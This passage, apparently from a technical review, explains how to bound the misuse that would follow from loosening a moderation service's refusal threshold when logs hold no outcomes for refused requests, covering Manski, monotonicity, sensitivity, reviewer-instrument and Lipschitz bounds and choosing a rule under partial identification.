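The bound has two weaknesses. If the outcome is a fixed grade that depends only on the text, σ_T is 0 and the bound is uninformative, however large the real error is. The proof also uses the raw weights, and an analyst who clips or smooths them can get a smaller standard error, but with an estimate biased towards the old policy's value.

Landesberg and Narayan measure β with target-typicality coverage. They score each response by its average negative log probability per token under the target model, so less typical responses score higher. They set a cut-off so that 90% of the target model's own responses score at or below it, which makes α equal to 0.9 by construction. Target-typicality coverage is the share of logged responses that score at or below the cut-off.

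Coverage in this sense falls quickly as responses get longer. In a simulation with exact weights, it dropped from over 80% for 25-token responses to under 1% for 400-token ones when the two policies differed moderately or strongly. It stayed above 70% beyond 100 tokens only for the smallest policy difference tested. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logged responses when coverage is below 70%, a threshold they chose for logs of about 5,000 records. At 70% the coverage factor is only 1.08, so a large error near that threshold would have to come mainly from the χ² term. An evaluator should therefore check both coverage and the χ² term.

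Effective sample size can't replace either check, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the logged weights. With the fixed threshold, removing the 5% draw raises the log's effective sample size from about 898,000 to 994,000 because the remaining weights are all equal, but the log then contains no information about answers in the band. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the resulting policy rankings stayed close to chance.

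Checks based on the variance of the estimate can miss the same problem. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes samples that lack the important cases, so the estimate is far too low even though all the weights are moderate and the variance looks reliable. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that an estimate is likely to pass a common variance test by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, regardless of how far apart the two distributions are.

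### Targets that stay within the logs

An evaluator can avoid the no-overlap region by choosing a different target policy that takes only actions the logging policy sometimes took. IPS is then unbiased again. With a fixed threshold, however, the only logged action in the band is refusal, so restricting the 0.9 rule this way gives the 0.8 rule the service already has. A service that insisted on this restriction could not loosen or tighten a fixed threshold.

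The restricted question can be useful if the service has made some random exceptions. Suppose it answered a random 5% of requests scoring between 0.8 and 0.85 and none above 0.85. The managers could then get a sound estimate for a cut-off of 0.85, which would allow half of the 6,000 extra answers. They would learn nothing about the other 3,000 requests, which are probably riskier. For policies that write whole responses, Landesberg and Narayan suggest that log-based evaluation may still work for short outputs, near-copies of the logging model and choices among tools.

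Strict restriction also has practical drawbacks. In the experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, it performed poorly and gained the least from additional data, probably because it often ruled out the best action. The system must also check every new request against the old policy to determine which actions are allowed. After several policy changes, a moderation service would have to keep several retired classifiers running.

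Sachdeva and colleagues prefer a looser restriction that caps the support divergence at a chosen level, and it did well on both of their datasets. For rare harms, the cap has to be very small. The 0.9 rule has a support divergence of 0.6%, so it would pass a cap of 1%, but the error could be up to 6,000 cases of misuse a month. If the managers could accept an error of at most 100 cases, the cap would have to be 0.01%, or 100 unsupported answers per million requests.

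## Bounds when the logs contain no comparable cases

Without random exceptions, a log from the 0.8 rule cannot show how many of the 6,000 requests in the band would end in misuse. We can still tell from the log that a looser rule would add at most 6,000 cases of misuse, because nothing changes outside the band. This is an example of partial identification, which finds the range of values that fit the data and the stated assumptions when these don't determine a single value.

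### Worst-case bounds

Khan and colleagues split the policy value into two parts, V(π) = V₁ + V₂. V₁ covers the actions that the logging policy sometimes took, and is all that IPS estimates. V₂ covers the no-overlap region, which IPS counts as zero. To bound V₂, an analyst needs only the lowest and highest values the outcome can take, ℓ and u, and the support divergence s:

ℓ · s ≤ V₂ ≤ u · s.

Researchers call these Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who published the main ideas around 1990. Their width is s · (u − ℓ), the share of changed decisions times the range of the outcome. In the example, s is 0.006 and the outcome is 0 or 1, so the looser rule adds between 0 and 6,000 cases of misuse a month. The bounds are sharp, meaning every total between them is compatible with the log.

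The width of the bounds depends on how many decisions change, so a small change in policy has a small worst case. A cut-off of 0.81 would add at most 600 cases. But the method needs an outcome with a known maximum. If the managers measured damage instead of counting cases, and one case could do a thousand times the damage of a typical one, the upper end would equal the damage from six million typical cases.

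Analysts can make the range needlessly wide by bounding each rule separately and subtracting. Suppose the managers care about accuracy, the number of requests a rule handles correctly by refusing those that would lead to misuse and answering the rest. Nobody knows what the 10,000 refused requests would have led to, so each rule could be right about none of them, all of them, or any number in between. Subtracting the separate ranges puts the difference between −10,000 and 10,000. But both rules refuse the 4,000 requests scoring 0.9 or more, so they are right or wrong about the same ones. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) bounds the difference directly. Here, that cancels the 4,000 and leaves a range of −6,000 to 6,000.

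### Assuming that misuse rises with the score

A classifier score should carry some information about risk, which motivates the monotonicity assumption that the expected misuse rate does not fall as the score rises. Under this assumption, since 12% of answered requests just below 0.8 end in misuse, at least 12% of the requests in the band would too if answered. This raises the lower bound from 0 to 720. The upper bound stays at 6,000. Lowering it would require outcomes from requests with even higher scores, which the service also refuses, or a limit on how fast misuse can rise with the score, such as a Lipschitz constant.

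The flat 12% model also predicted 720 cases, but as a best guess. If monotonicity holds, 720 is the most favourable total the looser rule could have.

Monotonicity can fail if the classifier scores how dangerous a topic is rather than how likely the user is to misuse the answer. Detailed questions about toxins might then score higher than vague ones, even though toxicologists may ask most of the detailed questions. Monotonicity can also fail when a score combines several policy areas, for example if a 0.85 for cybersecurity carries less risk than a 0.78 for biology.

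Attackers who reword a refused request until the service answers it will often end up with a score just under 0.8. The 12% rate there may therefore include many attackers who reworded their requests because of the cut-off, while people in the band who gave up after one refusal may be mostly harmless. In that case, 720 would be too high for a lower bound.

An analyst can check whether misuse rises with the score below 0.8. A fall anywhere in that range would be a good reason to drop the assumption, but a steady rise would not prove that the pattern continues above the cut-off.

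### Sampling error and identification error

Suppose the 12% rate comes from 1,000 answered requests that scored just below 0.8. The rate then has a standard error of about one percentage point, which gives the lower bound of 720 a standard error of about 62 cases. A full year of logs would reduce that error to about 18 cases but would not narrow the gap between 720 and 6,000, because the gap comes from missing outcomes.

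In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) uses "identification width" to mean the part of the uncertainty that more data of the same kind cannot shrink, and derives a rule for choosing which missing outcomes to recover first. In tests on loans with known repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes by this rule removed a median 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random choice. A moderation team could use the same idea to choose which unreviewed answers to investigate, but not for refused requests, because they have no misuse outcome to recover.

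A confidence interval for a bounded quantity has to allow for both kinds of error. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that an analyst can aim to cover either the whole range or just the true value, and that covering just the true value takes a shorter interval. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end. If it is close to the lower end, the estimated upper end will almost never fall below the true value by chance, so the analyst can allow the full 5% of errors at the lower end. The same argument applies at the upper end, so the analyst extends each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

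That shortcut fails when the range is narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. The real coverage of a 95% interval can drop towards 90%, and the interval can be shorter than it would be if the data determined the value exactly. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiplier c by solving

Φ(c + Δ/σ) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the estimated width of the range and σ is the larger of the two ends' standard errors. The solution is 1.96 when the width is zero, about 1.77 when it is half a standard error, and practically 1.645 once it is several standard errors.

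In the example, the width is 5,280 cases, or about 85 standard errors, so c is 1.645 and the interval runs from about 618 to 6,000. The upper end needs no extension because it is a count of last month's requests. An interval covering the whole range would start at 599. The choice between the two intervals hardly matters here because nearly all the uncertainty is identification error.

*More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) found that the original proof tacitly assumed that the estimated width of the bounds becomes extremely precise as the true width approaches zero. According to *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020), most bounds for missing data meet this condition, but bounds that combine several estimates may not. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) used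 these intervals for Manski, monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds on new ways of matching reviewers to papers. The conditions were hard to verify in that study, but two versions of the interval that rely on different conditions gave nearly identical results.

### Reviewers who saw more than the log

Human reviewers, like judges deciding bail, may act on facts missing from the log, such as an appeal. Suppose the service holds the 6,000 requests for reviewers, who release 1,500 for an answer and refuse the other 4,500. Of the 1,500 answers, 75 lead to misuse, a rate of 5%. Applying that rate to the whole band gives 300 cases. If the reviewers used the missing facts well, 300 is too low, because the requests they refused would have led to misuse more often. The Manski bounds are 75 and 4,575, since anywhere from none to all of the refused requests could have led to misuse.

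An analyst can narrow this range by limiting how much the refused requests differ from the released ones. Mansouri does so with a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1. Among requests with the same recorded features, the odds of misuse for refused requests may be at most Γ times the odds for released ones, and at least 1/Γ times. If the misuse rate among released requests is p, the highest rate allowed among refused ones is

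Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

With p = 5% and Γ = 3, the highest rate allowed is 13.6%, or 614 of the 4,500 refused requests, and the lowest is 1.7%, or 78 requests. Adding the 75 known cases gives a range of 153 to 689 for the band. If the analyst also assumes that the reviewers did not release the riskier requests, the lower end rises to 300.

Evaluators can't estimate Γ from the log, so they have to defend the chosen value on other grounds. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives a more general framework, which assumes limits on the difference in outcome rates between refused and released cases. These limits can range from no difference to Manski's worst case. They can also come from a proxy outcome that is available for everyone, such as whether a mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. A moderation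 team might use later bans of the same account as the proxy, if bans predict misuse equally well for released and refused users.

Other methods assume a limit on how much hidden facts could have influenced the decision. The best known is the marginal sensitivity model, for which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives sharp bounds. Rambachan and colleagues argue that limits on outcomes are easier to judge when people made the old decisions, and show how to translate the other models into such limits.

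Hidden confounding is harder to handle in long conversations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes bounds that allow a hidden factor to influence every decision in a sequence. These bounds widen exponentially with the number of decisions, and in medical applications they became uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5. When the hidden factor could influence only one decision, the bounds still supported conclusions at a Γ above 5. An evaluator would therefore do better to study a single review decision than a whole conversation with several reviewer interventions.

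Mansouri's method and that of Rambachan and colleagues both require every kind of case to have some chance of release. If reviewers never release requests for synthesis instructions, there is no rate p to adjust, and the same is true of the whole band under the fixed cut-off. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* fills such gaps by assuming that experts are right about the kinds of cases they almost always refuse. Under the fixed cut-off, this assumption would count all 6,000 requests as misuse, which turns the upper end of Manski's bounds into a point estimate. The assumption may be reasonable when experienced reviewers reach the same view independently, but these 6,000 refusals all came from one classifier, so they are not independent expert judgments.

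### Strict and lenient reviewers

Some reviewers release more requests than others, and a service can learn from the difference if it assigns requests to reviewers at random. Suppose two reviewers each receive 3,000 of the held requests. The strict one releases 300, of which 45 lead to misuse. The lenient one releases 1,200, of which 30 lead to misuse, so she is better at telling which requests would lead to misuse.

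Because requests were assigned at random, both groups should have the same misuse rate, apart from chance, if all requests were answered. The rate is at least 45/3,000, or 1.5%, in the strict reviewer's group. It is at most 61% in the lenient reviewer's group, where 30 known cases and 1,800 refusals add up to 1,830 of 3,000. Both limits apply to the whole band, so its total lies between 90 and 3,660. This range is narrower than the 75 to 4,575 from the pooled records, and it doesn't require a guess about Γ.

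Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive bounds of this form and prove that they are tight. They treat the assigned reviewer as an instrumental variable, which is a source of variation in decisions that is unrelated to the hidden facts. Three conditions must hold:

- Reviewers must differ in how often they release similar requests.
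- Assignment must be unrelated to the hidden facts and to the true outcome, given what is on record. This fails if senior reviewers get the hardest cases.
- The reviewer may affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release. This fails if lenient reviewers also add warnings to answers, or if the same person later decides what counts as misuse.

The analyst can get a single estimate by making a stronger assumption, that the hidden facts that make requests dangerous are unrelated to how much the reviewers' release decisions differ. The estimate is the difference in misuse between the reviewers divided by the difference in releases. In the example, this is (30 − 45)/(1,200 − 300), or −1.7%. A misuse rate can't be negative, so unless chance explains the result, the assumption is false here. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings. In their tests on 10,459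 loan records with ten simulated decision-makers, classifiers trained with the bounds did better than those trained with the single estimate, even when the assumption held.

Bounds across reviewers need more careful confidence intervals, because taking the highest of several noisy lower ends and the lowest of several noisy upper ends tends to make the estimated range too narrow.

### Improvements that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

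An analyst can sometimes prove that a new rule is better without narrowing the range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies this for rules that affect two groups, such as people who write in English and people who write in other languages. It measures each group's error rate and the gap between the groups' decision rates. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures and better on one.

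Missing labels make both the current rule's position and the frontier uncertain. The 2026 result reduces the problem to the scenario least favorable to any alternative rule, in which every missing label agrees with the current rule's decision. If the current rule is off the frontier even then, a single alternative rule has lower error rates for both groups, and no larger gap between the groups, whatever the missing labels are. Otherwise, the data cannot rule out that the current rule is already on the frontier.

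The test is hard to pass. In the reviewed band, refusing everything would be correct for the 75 known cases of misuse and, in this scenario, for all 4,500 unknown cases. The 1,425 harmless answers on record could not outweigh these. The result also excludes kinds of cases with no observed labels or only one type of outcome, so it can't justify loosening a fixed threshold.

### Choosing a rule from a range

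To decide whether to loosen the rule, the managers have to compare misuse with the benefit of answering legitimate requests. Suppose each legitimate request answered is worth 1 unit and each case of misuse costs 4. If M of the 6,000 requests end in misuse, loosening gains

(6,000 − M) − 4M = 6,000 − 5M.

Loosening is worthwhile if M is below 1,200, which is 20% of the band. Under monotonicity, M is between 720 and 6,000, so the gain from loosening is between −24,000 and 2,400 units a month.

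*Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) compares several ways to decide from such a range. Under dominance, the managers act only if one option is better throughout the range, which does not settle the choice here because the range includes zero. Under worst-case gain over the current policy, they change the rule only if the lowest possible gain is positive, so they keep the 0.8 rule.

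Minimax regret also counts missed benefits. Regret is the amount by which a choice falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and the managers pick the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret is 24,000 units for loosening the rule and 2,400 for keeping it, so they keep it. They can reduce the maximum regret slightly by answering a random share of the requests in the band. If the gain from loosening runs from a negative L to a positive U, the best share is U/(U − L), which here is 2,400/26,400, or about 9%. The maximum regret is then about 2,180 at either end of the range.

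The table applies these criteria to three sets of bounds. The last row is the reviewed band with Γ = 3, assuming that released requests are no riskier than refused ones. The gain is from answering the 4,500 refusals.

| Bounds | Gain from loosening | Dominance | Worst-case gain | Minimax regret | Share to answer if randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manski | −24,000 to 6,000 | No answer | Keep | Keep | 20% |
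| Monotonicity | −24,000 to 2,400 | No answer | Keep | Keep | 9% |
| Reviewed band | 1,430 to 3,375 | Loosen | Loosen | Loosen | 100% |

In the reviewed band, loosening remains the better choice until Γ reaches 4.75. Rambachan and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of breakdown value so that readers can judge whether hidden facts could plausibly matter that much.

Worst-case gain and minimax regret can lead to different decisions when misuse is less serious. If each case of misuse counted as a loss of only half a unit, as it might for mild spam, the gain from loosening the rule would range from −3,000 to 4,920 under monotonicity. The rule would still be kept under the worst-case criterion but loosened under minimax regret.

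Statistical theory doesn't settle which criterion to use. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that, for a broad class of problems, no decision rule is worse than another in every possible situation. When the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules also tie for the smallest maximum regret. All of these rules randomise for at least some data, and they can recommend different actions for the same data.

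Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that a rule which maximises worst-case welfare keeps the status quo regardless of the data. This is a serious objection to worst-case rules, as the fixed threshold shows. Without a further assumption, no log from the 0.8 rule can bring the upper end below 6,000, so the worst-case gain from loosening is always −24,000. If the true number of cases is 900, loosening would gain 1,500 units a month, but the service would never find out. A second service with the same traffic that started at 0.9 would see the 900 cases in its log and correctly keep the looser rule. The two services would use different rules indefinitely because they started with different thresholds.

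Too much caution can also mislead in less extreme cases. Cui constructs an example with no hidden confounding in which an ordinary analysis finds the best action for everyone, but using bounds that allow for confounding leads to the wrong action for one of two subgroups.

The best reply is that managers can apply a worst-case rule to the evidence they have and still collect more. Cui suggests a randomised experiment when the range includes zero. Answering the 9% share given by minimax regret would amount to such an experiment. It would produce about 545 answers a month and, if the true misuse rate is 15%, about 82 cases of misuse. That may be acceptable for spam but not for requests where a single answer could help someone kill many people. For those requests, keeping the strict rule is easier to defend, and a loss of 4 units per case is not a sensible assumption. For ordinary harms, a service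 that keeps its rule on worst-case grounds should also plan to collect some outcomes from above the cut-off, for example through small random audits.

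## Narrower bounds from smoothness

Under monotonicity, the looser rule would add between 720 and 6,000 cases of misuse a month. The upper figure requires the misuse rate to jump from 12% just below the cut-off to 100% just above it, which few people would believe. An analyst can rule out such a jump by assuming a limit on how fast the misuse rate changes with the score. Khan and colleagues show how to turn such a limit into bounds on the policy value.

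### The Lipschitz assumption

Let μ(x) be the expected outcome of answering a request with features x, and let dist(x, x′) be the distance between two requests. The function μ is L-Lipschitz if

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′) for every pair x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the expected outcome may change per unit of distance. If distance is the difference in score, L = 2 means the misuse rate can change by at most 2 percentage points when the score changes by 0.01. As L grows without limit, the bounds widen to the Manski bounds.

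The assumption applies to the expected outcome, not to each observed outcome. Suppose two requests score 0.790 and 0.791, and only one leads to misuse. Their observed outcomes differ by 1 over a distance of 0.001, so applying the assumption to observed outcomes would require an L of at least 1,000. A larger log would contain closer pairs and could require a larger L. The two requests could still both have an expected outcome of about 12%.

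Like IPS, the method assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action taken on a request and its outcome, and that the outcome doesn't depend on the actions taken on other requests. Other researchers have relaxed these assumptions. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses smoothness to bound the effects of treatments that vary by degree, such as a dose, when hidden factors influence who gets how much. *Partial Identification of Policy Values under Network Interference* covers cases where people's outcomes also depend on their neighbours' treatments.

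### The linear program and its solution

To find the lowest possible contribution of the no-overlap region, the analyst gives each request i a candidate value tᵢ for its expected outcome if answered. With π(x) and π₀(x) as the two policies' probabilities of answering, the problem is to minimise

(1/n) Σ_{i: π₀(Xᵢ) = 0} π(Xᵢ) · tᵢ

subject to

- |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L · dist(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of requests;
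- tᵢ = μ̂(Xᵢ) wherever π₀(Xᵢ) > 0;
- ℓ ≤ tᵢ ≤ u for every request.

Here μ̂ is a model fitted to the answered requests. The analyst uses its predictions to fix the values in the overlap region and ignores them elsewhere. Maximising the same sum gives the upper bound.

This is a linear program, meaning the objective and constraints are linear in the unknown values. A million requests would produce about 500 billion pairwise constraints, and the worst-case running time of a general solver grows with n⁵. But the analyst doesn't need a solver, because two refused requests never tighten each other's bounds.

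The analyst can set every refused request to its own lowest value, using only answered requests, without breaking any constraint. By the triangle inequality, a detour through another refused request is never shorter than the direct route, so it never gives a tighter bound. Suppose answered requests of type A have a 12% misuse rate, and L = 2. Refused request B is 0.02 away from A, and refused request C is 0.05 away from A and 0.04 away from B. The direct lower bound for C is 12% − 2 · 0.05 = 2%. Going through B gives a weaker lower bound of 12% − 2 · (0.02 + 0.04) = 0%.

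This gives a closed form for both bounds:

V₂ lower = (1/n) Σᵢ π(Xᵢ) · max{ ℓ, maxⱼ [ μ̂(Xⱼ) − L · dist(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ] }

V₂ upper = (1/n) Σᵢ π(Xᵢ) · min{ u, minⱼ [ μ̂(Xⱼ) + L · dist(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ] }.

Here i indexes requests in the no-overlap region, and j indexes requests in the overlap region. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* traces a closely related bound to McShane's 1934 work on extending Lipschitz functions. Khan and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, their estimates converge to the tightest bounds the assumption allows.

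The formula requires about six billion distances, one between each of the 6,000 requests in the band and each of the 990,000 answered ones. A faster version uses only the nearest answered request for each refused one. This can widen the bounds but never narrow them, so they remain valid.

The closed form does not generally hold when the analyst also assumes monotonicity. Suppose the service records separate scores for cybersecurity and biology, and refused request B scores higher than answered request A on both. Monotonicity then implies that B's misuse rate is at least 12%. Refused request C scores higher than A on one scale and lower on the other, so monotonicity does not directly bound C's rate. But if C is closer to B than to A, the smoothness bound on C's rate obtained through B is tighter than the one obtained through A. The two assumptions combine easily when there is a single score,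 but with several features the analyst has to solve the program numerically.

### The refusal example at different values of L

In the example, the nearest answered requests score just below 0.8 and have a misuse rate of 12%. With L = 2, the misuse rate at a score s in the band is at most 0.12 + 2(s − 0.8). This upper bound rises from 12% to 32% across the band and averages 22%, or 1,320 of the 6,000 requests. The lower bound, 0.12 − 2(s − 0.8), falls to zero at a score of 0.86, stays there, and averages 3.6%, or 216 requests. Monotonicity raises the lower bound to 720 requests.

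The last column of the table shows the cut-off with the highest worst-case gain if, as before, a legitimate answer counts as a gain of 1 unit and a case of misuse as a loss of 4.

| L | Misuse cases from smoothness | With monotonicity added | Worst-case gain from a 0.9 cut-off | Best worst-case cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 to 1,020 | 720 to 1,020 | 900 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 216 to 1,320 | 720 to 1,320 | −600 | 0.84 |
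| 5 | 86 to 2,220 | 720 to 2,220 | −5,100 | 0.816 |
| No limit | 0 to 6,000 | 720 to 6,000 | −24,000 | 0.80 |

Smoothness narrows the bounds most for small changes in the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.81 would add 600 answers, all within 0.01 of the old cut-off. If L = 2, between 66 and 78 of them would lead to misuse, compared with a Manski range of 0 to 600. If the change were a tenth as large, the Manski range would be a tenth as wide, but the smoothness range would be only about a hundredth as wide, because there would be fewer new answers and they would be closer to the old cut-off.

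A limit on L lets a cautious service move away from its current rule. Without one, a service that plans for the worst case would keep the 0.8 cut-off indefinitely. With L = 2, answering is worthwhile even in the worst case up to a score of 0.84, where the misuse rate could reach the break-even level of 20%. After a month with the cut-off at 0.84, the service would have outcomes up to that score and could repeat the calculation.

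*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning to learn new policies from data collected under a fixed rule. In one of its numerical examples, the existing rule takes an action only for cases at level 10 or above on an ordered scale, although the action would help everyone. The learned policy extends the action down to level 4, which improves welfare by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible policy. The new policy is guaranteed to be no worse than the old one only if L is large enough.

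### Slow convergence with many features

The bounds depend on accurate estimates of μ̂ at particular points, such as the misuse rate exactly at the cut-off. To estimate that rate, an analyst has to average over requests with nearby scores. Using a wider range of scores includes more requests but mixes in ones with different risks. The problem is worse with many features, because few logged requests are close to any given point on all of them.

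Khan and colleagues prove that, with d features and a sample of size n, the squared error of the estimated bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no estimator has a faster worst-case rate. The typical error is the square root of this and shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as much data. That is 8 times as much for one feature, 128 times for five, 1,024 times for eight and about a million times for 18. Halving the error of an ordinary average or a Manski bound takes only four times as much data.

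Adding features also tends to increase the distance between requests, which widens the bounds even when μ̂ is perfect. Khan and colleagues therefore advise against using the method with extremely high-dimensional data. That advice would rule out most direct uses of text embeddings, which represent a text as hundreds or thousands of numbers, even if outcomes vary smoothly with them.

A refusal threshold avoids much of this difficulty. Both rules in the example depend only on the score, so the analyst can use it as the only feature and assume that the average misuse rate varies smoothly with the score. This loses some detail about individual requests but makes convergence much faster.

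### Why standard confidence intervals fail

Imbens and Manski's confidence intervals require endpoint estimates whose errors are roughly normal and shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Estimated Lipschitz bounds converge more slowly, so the usual central limit theorem does not apply. Khan and colleagues prove only that, as the log grows, the estimated range widened by any small fixed margin will almost certainly contain the true value. They don't provide a 95% interval for a log of a given size.

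In the example, the 12% rate had a standard error of about one percentage point. If that rate is an average over scores spread evenly between 0.79 and 0.80, and L = 2, it could also be biased by up to one percentage point as an estimate of the rate at exactly 0.80. An interval based on the standard error alone ignores this possible bias. Narrowing the range of scores would reduce the bias but increase the standard error.

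Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, criticise the method of Khan and colleagues for depending on an accurate μ̂, especially in small samples. Their alternative uses a weighted average of observed outcomes, without a fitted model for the no-overlap region, and widens the interval to allow for the largest bias that any L-Lipschitz function could cause. They choose the weights that make this interval as short as possible. The interval is valid at any sample size if L is large enough and the noise is normally distributed with a known variance. Misuse outcomes are 0 or 1, so a moderation team would have to adapt the method.

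Ma and colleagues tested it on 539 people from an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed workers a bonus for finding a job. The experiment provided a benchmark for the true effect, and they resampled the data to create poor overlap. A standard estimator that dropped people with extreme propensities became increasingly likely to miss the true effect as overlap worsened. Their interval for the dropped group contained that group's effect but was wider than the standard interval.

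### Two experiments with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on a public dataset of yeast proteins, each with eight features between 0 and 1. After removing six rare classes, they had 1,299 records in four classes. The action was to guess a protein's class, and the outcome was 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The target policy sampled a class using probabilities from a logistic regression. The logging policy used the same probabilities but set those below 5% to zero, which created the no-overlap region.

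The table from Khan and colleagues shows how often the estimated range, widened by 0.01 at each end, contained the true policy value in 10,000 simulated logs.

| L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 85.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| No limit (Manski) | 75.0% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

The failures at L = 1 and L = 2 in large samples occurred because the fitted model changed faster than L allowed. The linear program then had no solution, which Khan and colleagues counted as a miss. At L = 2, the program had a solution in 99.5% of logs with 5,000 records but in 10.6% of logs with 10,000. The regularised logistic regression probably became steeper with more data, so the smallest acceptable L depends partly on the model and the sample size.

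With 1,000 records (first column), even the Manski bounds contained the true value only 75% of the time. Their assumption was correct by construction, so the misses must have come from sampling error. A manager who read these ranges as 95% confidence intervals would greatly overestimate how often they contain the true value.

A second test on the yeast data compared the widths of these ranges with those from the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues. Their method extrapolates from a confidence band that covers the whole outcome function at once, rather than from the fitted μ̂. With L = 1 and between 500 and 3,000 records, their ranges were 43% to 58% wider. Khan and colleagues consider the extra width unnecessary for evaluating a policy. However, it protects against sampling error in μ̂, which the narrower ranges don't do, so the comparison doesn't show that the narrower method is better in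 small samples.

The other experiment is closer to a change in a moderation threshold. In May 2009, Yahoo showed visitors to its front page articles chosen uniformly at random from a small pool. Khan and colleagues used 16,628 records from one hour, with five features per user and clicks as the outcome. They then simulated a more selective logging policy. Users who scored above 0.5 on one feature could see any article, while the others saw only articles from the half of the pool that seemed more promising. This left 10,086 records.

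The target policies lowered the threshold from 0.5, so more users could see any article. The selective log contained no outcomes for these new combinations of users and articles, but the original random data included those outcomes.

| New threshold | Share of records without overlap | Reduction in width from Manski bounds at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
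| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

Assuming smoothness helped most for the smallest changes, as in the refusal example. A model that simply extrapolated overestimated the click rate, and by more at lower thresholds. At larger values of L, the smoothness bounds consistently intersected the 95% confidence interval from the random data. The intersection was sometimes small, but this was also true of the Manski bounds, so Khan and colleagues attribute it to sampling error in the part of the estimate that had overlap.

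The bounds narrow partly because clicks are rare. The upper Manski bound assumes that every user clicks on every article in the no-overlap region, so even a weak smoothness assumption can lower it. Confirmed misuse is also rare in most traffic, so a moderation team could expect a similar benefit where the misuse rate just below the cut-off is low.

### Assigning reviewers to papers

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* applied smoothness to real reviewer assignments at two computer science venues, a workshop (95 papers and 35 reviewers) and the AAAI 2022 conference (8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers). Both venues assigned reviewers partly at random to make it harder for colluding reviewers to get each other's papers. The outcome was reviewers' self-reported expertise on the papers they reviewed.

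The features were the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's past work, the reviewer's bid for the paper and, at AAAI, the match between subject areas. The text was reduced to one similarity score, so there were only two or three features. Saveski and his co-authors applied the Lipschitz assumption to the reported outcomes, so noise in the reports inevitably violated it. Their program first replaced the outcomes with the closest values that satisfied the assumption. Khan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the peer-review study, later described the resulting bounds as suboptimal.

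Saveski and his co-authors chose values of L that fewer than 10%, 5% or 1% of pairs of observed outcomes violated. For AAAI, these were 30, 40 and 100. With L = 30, expertise could differ by at most 1 point on a scale from 0 to 5 when one of the three features differed by 0.1. The median distance from an unsupported assignment to the nearest observed one was 0.0011, and at that distance expertise could differ by at most 0.03 points with L = 30 and 0.11 points with L = 100.

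At AAAI, the Manski bounds were largely uninformative about the effect of changing the weight on text similarity, but the smoothness bounds suggested slightly higher expertise when that weight was at least as high as the conference had used. At the workshop, increasing the weight from 0.5 to between 0.75 and 0.9 significantly improved expertise even under the Manski bounds. Above 0.9, so many assignments lacked overlap that even the smoothness bounds became wide.

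Peer review is a favourable case because random assignment scattered observed pairs among the unobserved ones, while a fixed refusal threshold puts all the unobserved cases on one side of the threshold. In the example, the median request in the band is 0.05 away from the nearest answered request, so with L = 2 its misuse rate could differ from 12% by up to 10 percentage points.

### Choosing L

Khan and colleagues recommend deciding what a policy must achieve and then finding the largest L at which the bounds guarantee it. In the Yahoo experiment, the bounds guaranteed that the new policy with a threshold of 0.3 would meet a required click rate of at least 4.5% for any L up to 0.5. In the refusal example, the looser rule, with a cut-off of 0.9, breaks even at 1,200 cases of misuse. The upper bound on misuse is 720 + 300L for the values of L considered here, so the rule is sure to be worthwhile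 only if L is at most 1.6.

A slope in the logged data steeper than L is evidence that L is too small. Suppose the misuse rate is 8% at a score of 0.78 and 12% at 0.80. The slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2, which suggests that an L of 1.6 is too low. But if each rate comes from 1,000 requests, the slope has a standard error of about 0.7, so the evidence against 1.6 is weak. The steepest of many noisy slopes also tends to overestimate the true maximum.

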